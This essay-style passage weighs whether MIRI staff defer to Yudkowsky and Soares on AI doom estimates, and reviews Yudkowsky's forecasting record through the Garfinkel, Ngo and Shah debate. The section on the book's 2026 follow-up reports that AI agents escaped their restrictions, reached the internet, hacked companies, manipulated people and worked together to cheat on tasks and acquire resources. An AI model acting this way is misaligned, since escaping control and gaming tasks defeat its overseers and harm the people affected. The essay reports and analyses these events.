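Soares gives his own detailed reasons for his estimates. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he uses an example from protein engineering to argue that useful AI has to plan. Suppose engineers train a model to predict the position of every atom in a protein. Most of the atoms are in the middle of a huge enzyme, so nearly all of the model's effort goes to them. But the engineers care only about the few atoms at the binding site, where the enzyme reacts with other molecules. To produce a working design, an AI has to focus on the questions that affect the result, which Soares considers a form of planning towards a goal.

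Someone who had just copied Yudkowsky's number would struggle to produce this argument or to explain which of Carlsmith's definitions they would change and why. But Soares had worked alongside Yudkowsky for about seven years by then, and killer nanomachines are a favourite example of Yudkowsky's too. Soares is also one of the two people to whom others at MIRI are most likely to defer, so even if he reached his estimate independently, that doesn't show that they did.

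Giving reasons doesn't rule out deference either. Benson-Tilsen says his old explanation for working on decision theory was "also true and useful". He could have defended it in an argument, and a listener could not have known that Yudkowsky's example had mattered more to him.

The founders' stated policy is that researchers should not defer to them, in line with Yudkowsky's case against epistemic modesty. In the explanation that he and Soares endorsed in 2022, Bensinger wrote that MIRI wanted its researchers to build their own models of the problem and did not try to dictate anyone's p(doom). Researchers didn't need approval from Yudkowsky or Soares to choose a research direction. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI added that it should drop any "stereotypical" MIRI belief that turned out to be wrong.

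Dai's complaint is compatible with all this, because a general policy of thinking for yourself may do little to counter one person's confident tone. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky urges readers to face the world as they believe it to be, but he also tells them that plans they find promising almost certainly won't work, and he uses his own judgement as the standard for a good plan. A reader who took both pieces of advice would have trouble trusting any reason for hope.

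MIRI's staff have disagreed in public, or at least have been free to. Buck Shlegeris (2019), in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, invited questions from anyone while he worked there. He said that his answers would represent his own views and that as a rule he wouldn't show them to colleagues first. An organisation that required its staff to express the same views would be unlikely to allow that. The three MIRI researchers who answered 66 or 70 percent in 2021 are stronger evidence of independence, because they had not adopted the founders' near-certainty. They might still have deferred in part. Someone whose own reasoning pointed to 40 percent could have reached 70 by giving equal weight to the estimate of a colleague at 99.

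### What would separate deference from shared reasoning

If researchers had worked out their estimates separately, at least some of them would probably rely on different arguments. People have checked this only informally. Soares emphasises human incompetence and lack of time, while Harms emphasises how fragile human values are. MIRI states that it wrote *The Problem* independently of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but the two make much the same case and came out of the same small organisation. A better check would be to ask each researcher privately how far their estimate would fall if someone refuted the argument they find most convincing. A large fall would suggest that the estimate depends on that argument, while a small one could mean that the researcher has several independent reasons or simply trusts Yudkowsky.

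Another test of deference is whether the staff's estimates changed when the founders' did. Bensinger's impression that the staff's views hardly changed in the year after his survey is mild evidence against deference, because the founders had been getting gloomier. But a year is a short period, and no second round of the survey has been published to check his impression. Even if both groups' estimates had changed together, deference might not be the reason, because everyone at MIRI reads the same news. The most informative time to ask would have been just after "Death with Dignity", when Yudkowsky's opinion was suddenly prominent and the evidence had changed little.

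People who have thought a question through can usually describe the other side's view in terms that the other side accepts. Soares's comments are a small test of this. He suspected that Carlsmith thought of deferential AI as a system that doesn't plan, but Carlsmith's example of the perfect butler contradicts that reading. When Soares summarised one of Christiano's proposals, he warned that Christiano might not endorse the summary. So Soares knew the opposing views well enough to argue with them in detail, but misjudged at least one. No comparable record exists for the rest of the research staff. MIRI could produce one by having them write out Christiano's case and asking Christiano to mark their accounts.

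Benson-Tilsen suggests another difference in *Dangers of deference* (September 2022). People who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the detailed thinking that produced it, so they can't update it properly when evidence arrives. MIRI could easily test this the next time a laboratory publishes a major alignment result like *Teaching Claude Why*. Each researcher would write down how far the result moved their estimate, and why, before Yudkowsky or Soares comments on it. Researchers who had been deferring would find this hard.

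## Yudkowsky's forecasting record and the case against deferring to him

A researcher who moves her estimate towards Yudkowsky's is assuming that his judgement about AI is better than most people's. Some of his forecasts date from 1999, so they are old enough to check. Ben Garfinkel reviewed several in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He concluded that Yudkowsky's record was at best fairly mixed and that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel thought people should defer to him no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time thinking about AI risk.

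Garfinkel still thought misaligned AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk, and he put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe this century in the low-to-mid single digits, in percent. He also acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has often warned them against it. But he had come across the idea that Yudkowsky is virtually the only person who can think clearly about alignment, and he feared that inflated estimates would lead people to neglect other risks, make newcomers anxious and give the field a reputation as a cult.

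Garfinkel admitted that his examples were cherry-picked and that a fuller survey would "surely give a more positive impression". He thought a one-sided list was fair because Yudkowsky is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. Some of the texts were long, and Garfinkel hadn't fully read them or hadn't read them for more than a year. He saw about a 50 percent chance that he would later want to correct something.

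### How the six examples have held up

| Date | What Yudkowsky predicted, argued or did | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology able to destroy the planet arrives "no later than 2010" | Wrong about the date |
| 2001 | His team's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| From 2008 | A small team with little computing power builds an AI that rewrites itself and soon takes over | Wrong so far about the team and the computing power |
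| Early 2010s | The chance of doom from AI is around 50 percent | Unresolved |
| 2016 | Theorems about rational choice help show that advanced AI will be dangerous | A disputed argument, not a forecast |
| Up to 2022 | He gives no public account of these mistakes | Garfinkel knew of none |

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast. Laboratories could already position single atoms and make proteins to order, and he thought 100 kilobytes of information from the future would be enough to specify a protein that led to full nanotechnology overnight. He considered deliberate misuse of the technology a "virtual certainty" and believed civilisation would reach either superintelligence or extinction, so superintelligence had to come before nanotechnology. Garfinkel understands that this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

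Some readers thought it unfair to bring up something so old, and one compared it to digging out anybody's dumb high school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, start an organisation and spend years working to prevent it. He also thought the old belief was strikingly similar to what Yudkowsky now believes about AI.

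The similarity is real, but only the date in the 1999 forecast has proved wrong. Nobody has built the technology, so nobody knows whether people would have misused it as Yudkowsky expected. MIRI's official position on superintelligence is likewise a claim about what would happen if someone built it, and it gives no date. The 1999 forecast is therefore a better reason to distrust Yudkowsky on when a technology will arrive than on what it would do.

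His forecast about building AI was a worse error because it concerned his own field and work. In 2001 his institute was developing a programming language called Flare, which it promised in the documentation would solve problems that programmers couldn't realistically solve in any other language. By 2005 he had written an essay to recruit a few brilliant people to build AGI from a theory he had worked out. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that built on the main technical papers, though he hadn't properly read them. Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. That covers the 2001 forecast but not the recruitment essay, in which he still trusted his own theory of AI two years after he began to take alignment seriously.

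### The debate with Hanson

In his debate with Robin Hanson, which began in 2008, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture the future as "a brain in a box in a basement". He imagined that a team much like the small AI projects of the time would have some deep insights, work on them in private for a while and write an AI that could reprogram itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data.

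Yudkowsky had four main reasons, by Garfinkel's count:

- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The brain doesn't look all that complicated beside a computer operating system.
- Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, apparently because of a small improvement in the brain's architecture.
- Natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind.

Garfinkel considered these very weak support for such an extreme prediction. The size of the genome might mean that about ten million lines of code are enough for a system with human abilities, but a shortage of computing power could still hold developers back. Modern language models fit that description rather well, because fairly short programs train them on enormous amounts of data using enormous numbers of chips. Yudkowsky was arguably right that intelligence doesn't need a huge program but wrong to infer that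 it would need little computing power.

One of Garfinkel's criticisms goes too far. He writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 billion billion, in not much more than a week. But that figure came from Hanson, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except for the very last stage, after an AI has nanotechnology. He expected the AI to take some number of years to reach a critical point. Garfinkel quotes this answer in a footnote and argues that the prediction would still be extreme with half as many orders of magnitude. That is true, but years of build-up make the scenario less abrupt than Garfinkel's main text suggests.

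Hanson's judgment in the same debate wasn't always good either. He praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel thought some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's.

Of Yudkowsky's predictions, the one that has held up best since 2022 is that AI would speed up AI research. But this has happened at companies with vast computing resources, after years in which weaker models had already changed how programmers work. A basement project could still overtake these companies if someone finds a far cheaper way to build AI, but events so far have favoured Hanson's view of what AI progress requires.

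### Arguments he may have trusted too much

Garfinkel's next two examples are about how strong Yudkowsky thought certain arguments were. Garfinkel thought the case for AI risk in the early 2010s had important gaps, mainly because it assumed a very sudden takeoff, which nobody had properly justified. Many researchers later found that assumption less convincing. Garfinkel therefore objected to how confidently Yudkowsky presented the case in public.

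But Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent then, which is too low for someone who considers an argument decisive. If his memory is accurate, his tone was more confident than his estimate, which matters to readers who infer his probability from his tone. The estimate itself is a weak example of a bad forecast, because the outcome is still open and many of his critics now accept odds close to 50 percent if companies race to build superintelligence.

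The other example concerns "coherence arguments". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called utility. People who break the conditions can lose money for nothing. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. Yudkowsky put an argument of this kind at the start of a 2016 introduction to AI risk. He argued that a very capable AI wouldn't waste resources in this way, so people should expect it to act as if it maximises a utility function.

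Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that this rules out very little. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives the top score to exactly that sequence of twitches. Concluding that an AI will seize resources requires an assumption about what kinds of things it values, which isn't part of the theorem. Garfinkel found this convincing. But after reading comments by Shah and another reader, he realised there was a more charitable interpretation of how Yudkowsky had used the argument, and said he might drop the example.

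Garfinkel's last complaint was that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Yudkowsky has written about his early errors, but mainly to explain why he took so long to see that alignment was important and difficult. He says less about why he was so sure that nanotechnology was imminent or that a small team could build AGI. Garfinkel was relying on memory and a quick rereading, so he may have missed something. If he is right, this omission is more worrying than the forecasts, because someone who understands why a forecast failed is less likely to repeat the error.

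### What Yudkowsky saw before others

Yudkowsky's record should include his warnings about AI risk itself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about a draft of the book of the same name, Aaronson notes that Yudkowsky has been warning for decades that AI might soon exceed human abilities and kill everyone in pursuit of some strange goal. Garfinkel himself named Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularising the concern. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject his conclusions but call him the AI safety community's central figure.

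According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to their first major backer, Peter Thiel, whose investment helped start the race Yudkowsky had spent years warning about. Sam Altman once said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky recognised the importance of AI early, but failed to foresee, or at least to prevent, what ambitious people would do once he had persuaded them of it.

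His clearest success against a named rival came from an exchange with Christiano in November 2021. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that by 2025 an AI would perform well enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

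Yudkowsky had given the actual outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had, so anyone who had trusted the two equally on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. If no AI had succeeded, the same person should have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1 (92 divided by 84). The result is useful because both men stated their probabilities in advance. But it is a single result, and Yudkowsky hadn't claimed that gold was more likely than not. The question was also about how quickly AI would get better at mathematics, so it provides very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

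People who sounded more sober than Yudkowsky have since made large errors too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd found that readers would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever those leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

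This weakens the assumption that cautious people with good general forecasting records are the safest to follow on AI. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky forecasts well, which would take dated forecasts of the kind he discourages. The company leaders, whose forecasts of the speed of progress were closest, are building the technology he wants to stop, so people can expect rapid progress without sharing his view of the danger.

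### Whether to trust him less or correct his numbers

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the most detailed objection in the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He called it "transparently false" that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than other smart people who have thought about AI for a long time. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground makes some big mistakes, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. He also thought hindsight makes it hard to appreciate how much worse others would have been at inventing the arguments for AI risk.

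Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He proposed correcting for that and then giving the corrected worldview a lot of weight. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and much less useful for adopting exact probabilities.

Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually original without being unusually good at estimating probabilities. By 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously, but they still had to decide whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 percent or 99 percent.

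Shah added that exact numbers might not matter much to a researcher looking for new ideas, but they matter a lot to someone deciding how to spend money. His example was research to prevent pandemics that could wipe out humanity. If AI is going to kill everyone anyway, preventing such a pandemic saves no one in the long run, so the research has less long-term value the less likely humanity is to survive AI.

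| Chance that AI kills everyone | Factor by which the long-term value of pandemic research falls |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99.5% | 200 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 |

Shah used 99.99 percent as Yudkowsky's estimate, a figure he had heard second-hand and became less sure of during the discussion. Yudkowsky gave a reporter 99.5 percent. At that estimate, the research is worth a hundredth of what it would be worth at 50 percent, a difference still easily large enough to change how a foundation spends its money.

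Ngo replied that a funder can't adopt one of Yudkowsky's numbers without the others. Yudkowsky also thinks more money for alignment would achieve little, so a funder who accepted his whole view wouldn't simply move the pandemic budget to AI. Shah pointed out that such a funder could still find unusual things worth funding, such as paying influential people millions of dollars to spend a week engaging with the arguments.

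To show how little the correction for overconfidence might matter, Ngo considered a hypothetical organisation for improving Yudkowsky's health so that he could do more research. Suppose it is valuable only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, to which he gives 90 percent and everyone else gives 10. A funder who follows everyone else values it at 0.1. Another funder treats Yudkowsky as overconfident by a factor of two, which cuts his 90 percent to 45, and gives him 30 percent of the weight:

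0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

The two funders differ by a factor of two, which Ngo considered small for such an uncertain kind of spending.

Shah called this "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". If one person is 70 percent sure that treating children for intestinal worms works and another is 50 percent sure, their estimates of its value may differ by much more than a factor of 1.4, because they may also disagree about how much good it does when it works and what else the money could buy. Shah is right, because Ngo's calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what the organisation would achieve if Yudkowsky were right, and Yudkowsky's supporters and critics disagree about that kind of thing.

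Ngo then rephrased his proposal, saying that a funder should treat each worldview as an adviser with its own share of the budget, to spend on whatever it considers most important. The adviser representing Yudkowsky's worldview could then fund things that the others would never think of, without having to outbid them on every decision. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a credence of 15 or 20 percent. Shah accepted that this was a reasonable way to defer, but the size of the shares still mattered to him, because raising Yudkowsky's from 10 to 20 percent would double the money for his projects.

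Garfinkel's and Ngo's advice can produce the same estimate of the risk. Suppose a newcomer consults ten people. Nine say 25 percent, the median at the February 2026 summit, and Yudkowsky says 99.5. Counting all ten equally, as Garfinkel would, gives 32 percent. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving him 30 percent of the weight, as in Ngo's example, also gives 32 percent, because the larger weight offsets the halving. (This example only illustrates the arithmetic, since the summit asked about this century and Yudkowsky's figure had no deadline.) The two approaches differ much more when the newcomer has to decide what to work on.

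Ngo also suspected that the comparison was unfair. People who publish all-things-considered views will look better calibrated than people who publish inside views, even if they have contributed nothing of their own. If readers reward them for this, people end up deferring to others who were themselves deferring. This is a good point, but it doesn't excuse Yudkowsky's forecast about building AGI by 2010, because he was acting on that forecast.

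Another way to judge Yudkowsky is by the results of his advice. Shah thought the results of someone's past advice would be the best guide to their future advice but nearly impossible to assess. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's were easy to assess, because his main effect had been to get people working on technical alignment much earlier, which he expected Shah to agree was good. But Benson-Tilsen regrets the field's focus on technical research, so even this advice is in dispute.

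### What Garfinkel would change

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote a long comment on what he had got right and wrong. He conceded that readers could fairly call his central thesis "importantly under-supported". He said he had given evidence of Yudkowsky's overconfidence but had hardly tried to weigh it against the obvious reasons to defer to someone who developed many of the original arguments. He said that in a second version he would either defend the thesis properly or present the examples only as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are.

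He said the examples came from old papers, blog posts and mailing lists he had read years earlier to learn the history of the field. He came away from that reading with the impression that some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He used the examples that came to mind first. When he realised he couldn't show that they were representative, he dropped that claim and called them cherry-picked.

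On takeoff, he would now claim only that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident of a fast one. Later developments in AI would not refute this claim, because it is about what the evidence justified at the time.

He stood by most of the rest, including the view that Yudkowsky is biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also disputed the argument that a pioneer deserves special trust. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence justified. Someone who started out sceptical and was later persuaded has at least shown that they can change their mind.

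He also didn't think that Yudkowsky's good influence was a reason to defer to Yudkowsky. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written all the same things but never published them, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the ideas into people's heads. Yudkowsky would then deserve no credit for their effects, but his judgement would be just as reliable. This seems right, and it weakens Ngo's argument, which relies on how far the community has moved towards Yudkowsky's views. That movement is evidence for his views only if people moved because they had checked his arguments, rather than because they already trusted him.

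### The book after one year

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on September 16, 2026, reviews the year since the book came out. It describes AI agents learning to automate software tasks that take hours, and Anthropic finding nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model. In May, it reports, agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies, and in a similar incident involving Anthropic, an AI manipulated people. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and investigated their own mortality.

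These events fit the book's warnings about persistent problem-solvers better than they fit the idea that AI will remain a passive tool. They should have surprised anyone who took Yudkowsky for a fantasist because of his nanotechnology forecast. But the review is selective, as Garfinkel's list is, though in the opposite direction, because the people whose record is at stake chose the events. The events also aren't evidence for Yudkowsky's views over Christiano's, since Christiano expected early misbehaviour too.

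The book's main claim can't be tested until someone builds superintelligence, and reviewers have mostly judged its argument. Lawfare considered the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The events of 2026 bear mainly on the third. Collier's *More Was Possible* found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises it doesn't fully explain. The year's alarming news can't fix gaps in the book's argument, although it can make readers less likely to look for them.

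### How much such a record can show

Testing whether a forecaster's near-certainty is justified requires many predictions. If a forecaster makes 29 independent predictions at 99 percent confidence and all of them come true, that is just enough, by the usual statistical standard, to rule out that such predictions come true only 90 percent of the time. Showing that they come true at least 99 percent of the time would require 299 correct predictions in a row. Nobody, including Yudkowsky, has anything close to that record on transformative technology.

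Hand-picked failures can't show that Yudkowsky is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated person who makes 100 independent predictions at 99 percent confidence has a 26 percent chance of getting two or more wrong, and a critic could then publish only the failures. Yudkowsky also wasn't nearly certain of most of the forecasts on Garfinkel's list. For example, he called the 2010 date for nanotechnology his "own guess".

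The examples also aren't independent. Nanotechnology by 2010, AGI from his own small team and the brain in a basement all come from the same view of progress, in which a few insights suddenly give a few people enormous power. If that view is wrong, the three misses are closer to one mistake than to three. The mistake still matters, because the expectation of a sharp rise in capability came from the same view. It matters less to the argument that training leaves an AI's goals undetermined, which would apply just as well to a huge company improving its models year by year.

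A simple model shows how Yudkowsky's record could affect a newcomer who is deciding whether to defer to him. Suppose visionaries are either sound, with bold claims that come true 90 percent of the time, or merely dramatic, with bold claims that come true 20 percent of the time. If the newcomer thinks Yudkowsky is equally likely to be either, she should start by giving his next bold claim a 55 percent chance. She counts the three early forecasts as one miss and his early insight that AI would be hard to control as one hit. A dramatic visionary is eight times as likely as a sound one to produce the miss, and a sound one is four and a half times as likely to produce the hit. Together, they lower the chance that he is sound from 50 to 36 percent, and the chance that his next bold claim comes true from 55 to 45 percent.

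The inputs are invented, and a reader who counts the Olympiad result or the agents of 2026 as further hits will get a higher probability. But no number of hits can raise it above 90 percent, because even the sound visionary is assumed to be right at most 90 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent by deferring to Yudkowsky, the reader would have to assume from the start that some people's bold claims about unprecedented technology are almost always right, and a handful of mixed results can't support that assumption. For someone who reached 99 percent by working through the arguments, the nanotechnology forecast is little reason to change their mind unless they took one of their premises on his word.
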